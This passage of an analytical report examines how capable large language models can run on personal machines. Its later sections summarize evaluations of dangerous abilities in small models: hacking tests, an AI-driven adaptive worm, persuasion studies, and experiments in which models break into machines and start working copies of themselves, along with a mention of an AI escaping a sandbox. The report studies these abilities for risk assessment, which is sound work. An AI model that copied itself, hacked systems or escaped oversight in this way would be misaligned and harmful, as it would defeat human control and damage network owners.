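Drafting addresses the delay more directly, because a chain can check several guessed tokens in one trip. *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference* (2025) gives the approximate saving per token:

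> time saved = (stages − 1) × delay per link × (tokens checked − 1) ÷ tokens checked

With ten stages and 50 milliseconds per link, each token would spend 450 milliseconds in transit. Checking five tokens at once would save 360 of those milliseconds per token, provided all the guesses are right. In practice, the method in that paper was 15% to 20% faster than a simpler form of drafting.

Drafting can also slow generation over slow connections, because the chain has to transmit every wrong guess too. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) found in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* that it could make an internet-based system slower than no drafting at all. Their system, BloomBee, discards unpromising guesses before sending them, compresses the data, and gives more layers to machines with good connections. Together these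 measures raised total output by up to 1.76 times compared with earlier systems, including Petals.

Kimi K3 would still be slow on gaming PCs. Its 93 layers average about 17 GB each, so a card with 24 GB or 32 GB could hold only one. The chain would need about 93 stages, and at 50 milliseconds per stage, each token would take almost 5 seconds. A 20,000-token answer would take 26 hours, or about seven if drafting helped as much as it did in LMSYS's tests. Laptops with 128 GB could hold six layers each, which would reduce the chain to 16 stages and the time to four and a half hours without drafting. One person with four Macs would get the same answer in 23 minutes.

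Starlog's *Shard* describes a research project that reportedly ran a 671-billion-parameter model much faster, at 30 tokens a second, on graphics cards connected over the internet. No independent test has confirmed the result. That speed allows 33 milliseconds per token, less than a single 50-millisecond stage. It might be possible with a few large cards located close together and drafting that yields several tokens per trip, but it would be much harder with dozens of gaming PCs in different countries.

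Internet chains work better for jobs with many independent requests. In a chain of ten machines, a single request leaves nine idle at any moment. If ten requests follow one another down the chain, all the machines stay busy and total output rises from 2 tokens a second to 20, though each request still gets only 2. Bandwidth matters more when many requests run at once. Chen and colleagues ran 32 requests at once through three RTX 5090s in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, and the network took 57% of the time, compared with 18% in a data center. They designed BloomBee for work that can wait, such as processing large collections of documents.

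Prime Intellect's *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025) introduced software for running models on consumer graphics cards despite internet delays of 100 milliseconds. The company then used the software to generate training data in a public project. Some of the models it ran, such as DeepSeek's R1, were too large for one card.

Under the draft treaty, a chain of 93 gaming PCs would count as a single covered cluster because the machines work together and have more than 1,280 GB of memory in total. Each PC on its own would be exempt. Inspectors could not guard the cluster at one address, the way they could guard a server with eight B300s.

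## How long does large-model capability take to reach personal machines?

In 2023 and 2024, models that run on gaming cards usually took four to ten months to match a new frontier model on a test of difficult science questions. Nobody can yet measure this lag for today's frontier models. In a halt, the lag determines how much time governments have before home computers can do what only data centers can do now.

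### Looking backward and looking forward

Most published lags measure how long ago the frontier first scored as high as today's local models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, contrasts this backward-looking gap with the forward-looking one, which is how long the weaker group will take to reach the current frontier. Estimating the forward-looking gap requires assumptions about future computing power, talent and much else.

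A simplified calculation shows why a backward lag can't stand in for a forward one:

> backward lag = gap in points ÷ the frontier's past rate of improvement
>
> forward lag = gap in points ÷ local models' future rate of improvement

Suppose local models are 12 points behind a frontier that has been gaining 18 points a year. The backward lag is eight months, meaning the frontier was at the local models' current level eight months ago. If local models also gain 18 points a year, they will match today's frontier in eight months, but if they gain only 9 points a year, they will need sixteen months.

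The forward lag is already known for older frontier models. The table uses GPQA Diamond scores that Epoch AI collected in August 2025 and Epoch's limits on model size for gaming cards.

| Frontier model | Release | First local model to match it | Forward lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 31% | June 2023 | Phi 3 Medium, 33% | 10 months |
| Claude 3 Opus, 47% | February 2024 | Phi 4, 57.5% | 9 months |
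| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 54% | June 2024 | Phi 4, 57.5% | 6 months |
| o1-mini (high), 62% | September 2024 | DeepSeek R1 (Qwen 32B), 62% | 4 months |
| o1, 75% | December 2024 | none by mid-August 2025 | more than 8 months |

If the trend in the first four rows had continued, a local model would have matched o1 by about April 2025. LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B came within a point of o1 in July, but no local model in Epoch's data had reached 75% at the time of publication.

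*How far behind are open models?*, the analysis of 17 public and private benchmarks, addresses only the backward question because gaps like this one are still open.

Extrapolating a shrinking backward lag is also risky. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin calculated the date in the title from how long open-weight models had taken to catch up on the Intelligence Index. In mid-November, two closed models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, still led the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI.

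### Two years on the same laptop

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open-weight model that could run on the most expensive MacBook Pro on sale, which had 128 GB of memory throughout the period. A model qualified if a compressed version fit in memory and generated at least 5 tokens a second. The scores are for the uncompressed models and all use version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index.

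| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 |

The improvement is real, but the March 2025 score of 14 is too low. It should be at least 16, the earlier score, because the best available model can't get worse. Alibaba also released QwQ-32B that month, a reasoning model that would fit easily. On the mid-2025 version of the index, QwQ-32B scored 48, compared with 26 for the older Qwen2.5 32B and 49 for gpt-oss-20B, the smaller counterpart of gpt-oss-120B. Part of the jump from 14 to 33 had therefore probably happened by March.

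According to the article, "intelligence" on the laptop doubled every 10.7 months, more than twice as fast as Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. But unlike a transistor count, an index score depends on how hard the tests are, so doubling it has no definite meaning. If Artificial Analysis had added an easy test on which every model scores 90, and given it half the weight, the same models' scores would have gone from 50 to 68.5, which is less than a doubling, even though the models would be just as capable.

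The article's forecast has the same problem. It extrapolates to a score of about 75 by May 2027, but doubling every 10.7 months would give a score of 102, and most of the tests in the index have a maximum score of 100.

The Intelligence Index has changed since May, so the Progress Index is a better way to extend the series. In November, gpt-oss-120B scored 240 on the Progress Index, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which should fit on the same laptop, scored 320. That 80-point rise is about twice what Qwen3.8 27B gains from reasoning at length.

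### Why small models improved

In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) measured "capability density," or how much capability a model has per parameter. They found that the highest density among open-weight models doubled about every 3.3 months on five common benchmarks, so a developer could match a given model with half as many parameters about three months later. They caution that the rate depends on the benchmarks and reference models used. They studied base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into an assistant or agent.

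One way to raise density is distillation, which trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The teacher writes solutions to many problems, and the student learns to predict them token by token. A developer with full access to the teacher can also train the student to copy the scores the teacher gives every possible next token, which carry more information than the chosen token alone.

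In Epoch's data, Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond in September 2024. Four months later, a Qwen model of the same size scored 62% after DeepSeek trained it on the outputs of its 671-billion-parameter R1. However, the newer model also learned to reason at length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of training on a larger model's outputs.

Reinforcement learning can produce similar gains. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Alibaba relied heavily on this method for QwQ-32B. That model scored 59% on GPQA Diamond, slightly below DeepSeek's distilled model, but it scored higher on the Intelligence Index, with 48 to the distilled model's 41.

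Developers also train small models on far more text than they used to. Epoch AI found that the amount of training data per active parameter in open-weight models had grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022. By August 2025, recent models used about 20 times as much data per parameter as the 2022 "Chinchilla" research recommends for getting the most capability from a fixed amount of training compute. This makes training less efficient, but it produces a smaller model for the same capability, which is easier to fit in 24 GB of memory.

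Sparse designs make large models fast enough for a laptop, but they explain less of the gain in laptop capability than the laptop series suggests. The dense Qwen3.6 27B scored within a point of the sparse DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has ten times as many parameters.

Better hardware has contributed little to bringing large-model capability to personal machines. According to *Intelligence Per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), computing per watt doubled every year and a half from 1946 to 2009, which let work move from mainframes to personal computers. The memory of gaming cards, which limits the size of the models they can run, has grown much more slowly. Moving from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090 raised Epoch's size limit from 28 to 40 billion parameters. If capability per parameter doubles every 3.3 months, better training would give the same benefit in less than two months.

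### How fast does the training cost of a given ability fall?

If training a model of a given ability becomes cheaper, more developers can afford to do it. Estimates of how quickly the cost falls differ by a factor of ten.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

> capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

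Here k measures how much a model gains from more compute, and b measures the quality of its algorithms and data. When b rises over a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(rise in b ÷ k). With a rise of 0.297 and a k of 0.168, that is a factor of about 6 a year. But k was estimated from only 12 models, in three generations of Meta's Llama. Estimating it from one generation at a time gives factors from 4 to 20, and statistical error widens the range to between 1 and 50.

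A MIRI researcher estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given level of the Intelligence Index fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, based on models released between 2023 and 2025. For each level, the researcher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had. The median across levels was 16, and a weighted average was almost 60.

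Much of the difference comes from what each estimate measures. Ho and colleagues wanted to know how fast algorithms improve at the frontier, so they left out distilled models, whose ability comes partly from the compute used to train a teacher model. The MIRI researcher wanted to know how fast others catch up. Including distilled models makes sense for that question, because the teacher already exists and followers don't have to train it. When Ho and colleagues tried almost the same method as the MIRI researcher, they got a median of about 10.

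The higher estimate is also biased somewhat upward. It counts reasoning models at their best settings, but these need less training compute partly because they do more work for each answer, which takes time on a laptop. Later models may also be better tuned to the tests. Picking the model with the lowest estimated training compute at each level also favors models whose compute was underestimated. The rates for individual levels ranged from 2 to about 30,000 times a year, so neither 16 nor 60 is precise. The researcher's overall guess was 20, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 200.

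Gundlach and colleagues look at prices instead of training compute, and attribute only about a threefold improvement a year to better algorithms. Their measure includes the cost of long answers, which estimates based on training compute ignore.

In one example of fast progress, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B, which came out seven and a half months earlier. The newer model used about a tenth of the training compute and fits on a gaming graphics card, while the 72-billion-parameter model needs a large laptop.

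Reducing the compute needed for training doesn't shrink models by the same factor, though. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text, and under the Chinchilla rule the two grow in proportion. A 6-fold reduction in compute would therefore cut the number of parameters by a factor of only about 2.4, the square root of 6. Developers can shrink the model further by training it on more text, which may be why capability density has risen so much faster.

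### What could slow the trend

With memory chips in short supply, further progress will have to come mostly from the models themselves, and factual knowledge may be the firmest limit on those. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and fitted this formula:

> accuracy = constant + 0.149 × log10(parameters) + monthly gain × months

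If the densing law held for factual knowledge, the factual accuracy of models of a fixed size would rise by about 1.3 percentage points a month. The observed gain was 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Small models have become much better at reasoning, but apparently no better at answering factual questions than older models of the same size.

Developers could also stop publishing their best models. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* treats three outcomes as plausible for a hypothetical Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos: an ordinary open release, limited access, and complete secrecy. This might affect local models less than large ones. Google and OpenAI keep their best models closed but have published small ones, and a Chinese company could do the same, perhaps after distilling its secret model into the public one.

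Blocking distillation could also slow Chinese developers down, if Anthropic is right that they keep up partly by copying the abilities of American models through large-scale distillation. They have less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Anthropic competes with these companies, and others doubt that distillation matters so much. Lambert argues in his newsletter, Interconnects, that it contributed relatively little, if anything, to Kimi K3. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), also from Interconnects, adds that new rules on distillation won't decide the balance between open and closed models. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investor Sequoia Capital, gives distillation more credit, especially for the last step from a strong model to a nearly frontier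 one. Sequoia expects enforcement only to make distillation harder, slower and more expensive.

The dispute is less important for local models than it sounds. Alibaba can use its own 2.4-trillion-parameter model as a teacher, and anyone can use Kimi K3's published weights. Blocking access to closed models would limit how good the teachers get, but developers could still make small models nearly as good as the large open ones.

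A halt would have a bigger effect than any of these, because training new models requires data centers. People could still fine-tune and compress the models they already had. The forecasts below all assume that developers keep training new models.

### Forecasts with dates

In mid-2026, Osman predicted that within about 18 months, by late 2027, a single RTX 5090 would run a new model with ability similar to that of the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2. This is one developer's extrapolation, based largely on the densing law, and he calls it conservative.

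The forecast depends heavily on the assumed rate. An RTX 5090 holds about 45 billion parameters at 4 bits, so the new model would have to be 16 or 17 times smaller than GLM-5.2 to fit. The table shows how long that would take at different rates. The first three rates assume that developers split compute savings evenly between making models smaller and training them on less text.

| Basis | Yearly fall in parameters | Time needed |
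|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 6 times less compute a year | 2.4 times | about 3 years |
| MIRI researcher's median, 16 times | 4 times | 2 years |
| MIRI researcher's average, 60 times | 7.7 times | 16 months |
| Densing law | 12 times | 13 months |

By one measure, Osman's prediction nearly came true within weeks, when Qwen3.8 27B scored within a point of GLM-5.2 on the August version of the Intelligence Index. But the gap is much wider on the later, harder version, and Osman didn't name a test for judging the prediction. By the formula in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a 45-billion-parameter model would also score about 18 percentage points lower than GLM-5.2 on factual questions, however good its reasoning.

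Pateder makes a more ambitious forecast in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, which is also one person's extrapolation. He expects that by early 2029, a model that matches Claude Fable 5 on benchmarks will run in 16 GB of memory, the amount in a laptop that costs about $1,000. He assumes that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months, that progress continues, and that laptops don't improve. He expects models that run in 16 GB to match Fable 5 in real use 6 to 12 months later, between mid-2029 and early 2030.

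Fable 5's size isn't public, but Kimi K3, which came within three points of it on the Intelligence Index, has 2.8 trillion parameters. A 16 GB laptop might hold 20 billion. To close that gap by early 2029, the number of parameters needed would have to halve about every four months for two and a half years. That is slightly slower than the densing law predicts, but it would have to continue for longer than Xiao and colleagues had data to confirm. Pateder considers his assumption about laptops conservative, but with memory prices rising, a $1,000 laptop might soon have less than 16 GB.

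## Which dangerous capabilities have been measured in models small enough for a personal machine?

Researchers have measured hacking, persuasion and self-copying in models small enough for a personal machine. In one test, a 27-billion-parameter model broke into another computer and started a working copy of itself there in a third of its attempts, though the test ran on data-center hardware and the target had no defenses. In another, an 8-billion-parameter model changed people's political opinions about as much as OpenAI's GPT-4o did, but it had help from a version of GPT-4o.

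### Why a lag in months doesn't settle the danger

A model can do harm if it is capable enough for a particular harmful task, even if other models are more capable. Writing a convincing scam email, for example, takes much less ability than breaking into a bank. A local model that can already do a harmful task will still be able to do it as frontier models improve.

The task can get harder, though, because people defend themselves. Suppose frontier models learn to find a certain kind of software flaw in January, and local models can do the same by September. If everyone has fixed the flaws by May, the local models' new skill is nearly useless to an attacker. If the repairs take until the following January, attackers have four months to use it. Counting from the date when a frontier model first has the ability:

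> period of exposure = time to complete the defense − local models' lag

A negative result means the defenders finished in time. Whether an eight-month lag is reassuring therefore depends on how fast people repair their systems, which no AI benchmark measures.

Defenders are often slow to patch known flaws, and they can also be slow to notice an attack. WannaCry and NotPetya were computer worms, malicious programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, and both spread around the world in 2017. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, point out that both worms used a flaw for which a patch had existed for months. NotPetya still caused more than $10 billion in damage. In 2025, the median intruder spent 14 days in a network before being detected, according to figures from the security company Mandiant cited in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling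 Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) regards the lag of open-weight models as preparation time, because defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have anything similar. But defenders don't automatically benefit from newer models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes the lag between release dates from the time attackers need to find an adequate substitute and the time defenders need to put protection in place. In an example it gives, Hugging Face staff wanted AI help to analyze a live attack. The commercial models they tried refused to examine the attackers' files, so they ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own hardware.

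A halt would remove much of the defenders' advantage. Their frontier models would shut down with the data centers, and so would GLM-5.2 unless they had a server outside the halt. Attackers and defenders would both be left with local models. Repairs made beforehand would remain in place, so how defenders used the lag before the emergency would matter more than what they could do during it.

### Hacking tests of large open models

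In July 2026, AISI compared open-weight and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

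The gap was wider for long attacks. AISI's main simulated network has about 20 computers, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already behind the frontier when it was released. AISI considers these results weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it has only a few such networks.

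Kimi K3 scored higher than any earlier open-weight model but far below the leading American models. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets toward turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On the 32-step network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times.

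K3 had come within three points of Claude Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index in the same month, so two models can score close together on an average of general tests and still differ widely in hacking ability. None of these models fits on a personal machine, so the results are not direct evidence about local models.

The results are also weak evidence about attacks on well-defended systems, because AISI's networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The developer of Beam, an open-weight model, included 50 hacking puzzles in its own safety tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls a strong score on them necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model would help in real attacks.

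### Hacking tests of small models

Small models from 2024 were bad at hacking. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (2026) summarizes earlier work on privilege escalation, a standard step in an intrusion where an attacker who has already entered a machine gains administrator rights on it. In that work, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could do this automatically, while Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters did badly even with human guidance.

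*From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (2026) tested still smaller models, with fewer than 2 billion parameters, on writing malicious code for use after a break-in, and identified a minimum capacity for the task. That limit matters more for malware that must carry its own model in a small file than for an attacker with a PC, which can hold a model more than ten times as large.

The most widely quoted result for newer small models comes from AISLE, a security company. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, along with examples of serious flaws the model had found in widely used software. AISLE gave the same flaws to small open-weight models. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that these models "recovered much of the same analysis" and concludes that the system around a model matters more than the model. AISLE has a commercial interest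 in that conclusion.

Results varied a lot from flaw to flaw. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, Qwen3 32B did well on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system but labeled the faulty code in OpenBSD as robust. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which fits on a large laptop, worked out the full published attack on OpenBSD in one run and proposed essentially the real fix. Closed models were uneven too. In a separate test by the company Vidoc, Claude Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw three times out of three, while GPT-5.4 never did.

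The main objection is that AISLE gave the models an easier job than Mythos had. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* notes that AISLE showed them which code to examine, described the type of flaw, and gave them hints. A commenter in the discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* adds that the models caught the flaw in 18 of 18 cases but raised a false alarm in 12 of 18. At that rate, a model that checked 1,000 sound pieces of code would wrongly flag about 670. AISLE's test is decent evidence that small models can understand a serious flaw, but weak evidence that they can find one in a large program.

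In a more worrying experiment, Guan and colleagues built a worm that uses a language model to examine each new machine and work out how to attack it. Older worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they exploit stops them. In each of 15 trials, the AI-driven worm ran for seven days in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. On average, it gained administrator-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. It also used published security advisories to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended.

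The model, publicly available and from 2025, fits on a single data-center card with 80 GB of memory. It may be too large for a gaming PC, but a laptop with 128 GB should hold it. Guan and colleagues argue that models of this size already make good enough decisions and mainly lack specialized knowledge, which the software around their model supplied. If they are right, small models' poor factual recall protects people less than it seems to.

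But Guan and colleagues made the network easy to attack. Every machine had at least one exploitable flaw, and none ran software that actively fights intruders. They also chose not to make the worm hard to detect. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the experiment is stronger evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can hide, and ordinary measures such as patching and isolating infected machines would still block its spread. The worm also depends on finding machines with powerful graphics chips. During a halt, it would lose any of those machines that were in data centers and need a model small enough to run on the remaining gaming PCs.

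The security researcher Thomas Ptacek also thinks that hacking doesn't require a frontier model. Willison (2026) quotes his reaction to an AI system's escape from an OpenAI sandbox, an isolated test environment. Ptacek believes that a 2025 open-weight model with purpose-built hacking software could make the same kind of escape and hack most networks. This is his opinion rather than a test result, and he doesn't specify the model's size. If the software matters that much, a small model could suddenly become more dangerous without any new training. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that such software becomes a commodity as soon as someone publishes it.

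### Persuasion

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Almost 77,000 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about a political issue, and rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' average opinions afterward.

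Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary model small enough for a phone, shifted opinions by about 6 points. That is about 70% of the 8.6-point shift from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a leading closed model released around the same time. A later version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 points, and the much larger GPT-4.5 by 10.5.

Hackenburg and colleagues then raised the small model's effect to about 9 points, level with the older GPT-4o. At each turn, the small model drafted at least 12 replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The gain was about as large as the gain from using a far bigger model. Across all models, persuasion rose by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in training compute:

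> extra persuasion, in points = 1.59 × log10(ratio of training compute)

Llama 3.1 405B took about 50 times as much compute to train as the 8-billion-parameter version, which by this formula is worth 2.7 points.

However, the second model was a version of GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 conversations. It would stop working in a halt, so a propagandist would need to prepare an open-weight replacement in advance, and a small one might not choose replies as well. Drafting the 12 replies would be easier, since a gaming card can write several at once.

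Persuasion also has no obvious threshold. A 6-point shift in one person's opinion does little harm, but the harm grows with the number of people who talk to the model. The participants were paid and talked for nine minutes on average. A propagandist would have to find people willing to talk that long without pay. But 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's initial effect remained a month later.

The most persuasive models filled their messages with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Small models' poor knowledge may therefore not stop them from being persuasive, since false claims can persuade people too.

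### Biology

AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that frontier models outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended chemistry and biology questions, writing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting experiments. AISI also warns that its hacking results don't support conclusions about other abilities, so the 4-to-7-month lag may not apply to biology, even for large open models.

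If the usual lag for a gaming PC applied, local models would have reached the level of that report sometime in 2026. But laboratory biology depends on many specific facts, which small models recall poorly without reference material. Beating experts on written questions also doesn't mean a model can help someone cause mass harm, because a person still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work.

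To find out whether a local model passes a dangerous level, evaluators would have to give it the same biology tests as a frontier model, preferably with and without reference material. Without such scores, the ability of a model like Qwen3.8 27B is unknown and may not be low.

### Running and copying themselves

A model that could copy itself to new machines would be harder to switch off. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) claimed that two models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, could do this. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 32 models and found that 11 succeeded. Qwen2.5 14B succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Qwen2.5 32B succeeded in 7 of 10, as did a 123-billion-parameter model from Mistral.

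This was a modest feat because Pan and colleagues gave the models credentials for the new machine and ready-made scripts for starting the copy. The models still had to find the scripts and install missing software, but they didn't have to break in anywhere. The success rates are also rough, since each model had only ten attempts. For Qwen2.5 14B, the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 60%.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) added a break-in to the replication task. The paper is from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. Each model had to find a flaw in a web application, take control of the machine running it, and set up a working copy of an AI model there. The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused.

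| Model | Total parameters | Took full control of the machine | Set up a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 35 billion | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 35 billion | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion | 58% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5 122B-A10B | 122 billion | 64% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | not public | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | not public | 97% | 81% |

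GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of runs, the same as Qwen3.6 27B, but the two faced different conditions, so the result doesn't show that the 27-billion-parameter model is as good at hacking as GPT-5.4. The open-weight models could hand the copying over to a second agent with an empty context, while the closed models did everything in one session. The closed models also couldn't copy their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5 122B (119 GB) instead.

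In another run, Qwen3.6 27B spread through a chain of rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. It took 2 hours and 41 minutes to break into three of them in turn, using a different flaw each time, and had no human help after the first instruction.

All of these machines had data-center chips. Air and colleagues say that the smaller models put the result within reach of consumer hardware, which is plausible but untested. Qwen3.6 27B fits on a gaming card at 4 bits, and in other tests it used tools almost as reliably at that precision. But a gaming card leaves less room for text, and Air and colleagues report that running out of room was a typical reason for failed runs.

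Critics say the targets were far too easy. One expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* compared the test environments to "soft jelly". Each target had one simple flaw and stored the login details needed to take over the machine, which real web applications rarely do. The targets also had no firewalls or intrusion detection. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving such large files would look suspicious on a monitored network. That objection is weaker for small models, since a compressed 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 17 GB rather than 119 GB.

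Air and colleagues concede most of this. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding machines that are reachable, are vulnerable and have a large enough graphics chip. Few servers on the public internet qualify. Many gaming PCs have a large enough chip, but most sit behind a home router that blocks uninvited connections, so a model would need a different kind of attack to reach them.

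The models also copied themselves because the researchers told them to. Air and colleagues note that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. This is somewhat reassuring about AI systems acting on their own, but criminals can give the same instruction.

Hintze (2026) tested a related ability in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, asking models to write a program that trains a tiny language model, which must then reproduce the program. Five of nine flagship models succeeded, and so did Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. None of the 18 models that Hintze ran locally at 4 bits succeeded, and he suggests that models small enough to run locally can't yet do this.

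His own results count against that reading, because the two open-weight models that succeeded also fit on a gaming card at 4 bits. Most of the 18 local models were older or much smaller, and he tried some of them only once. The newer Qwen3.8 27B failed where its predecessor succeeded, so chance may have played a large part. The task is also far from escaping control, since the program reproduces a tiny model rather than the model that wrote the program.

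To survive on its own, an AI system would need to do more than copy itself. RepliBench, an earlier set of tests that Air and colleagues describe, also covers obtaining resources, such as money or computing power, and staying in place once installed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a frontier model from February 2025, had a success rate above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks when allowed ten tries. Neither Pan and colleagues nor Air and colleagues tested whether a small model could earn money, pay for servers or keep running for weeks while people tried to remove it.
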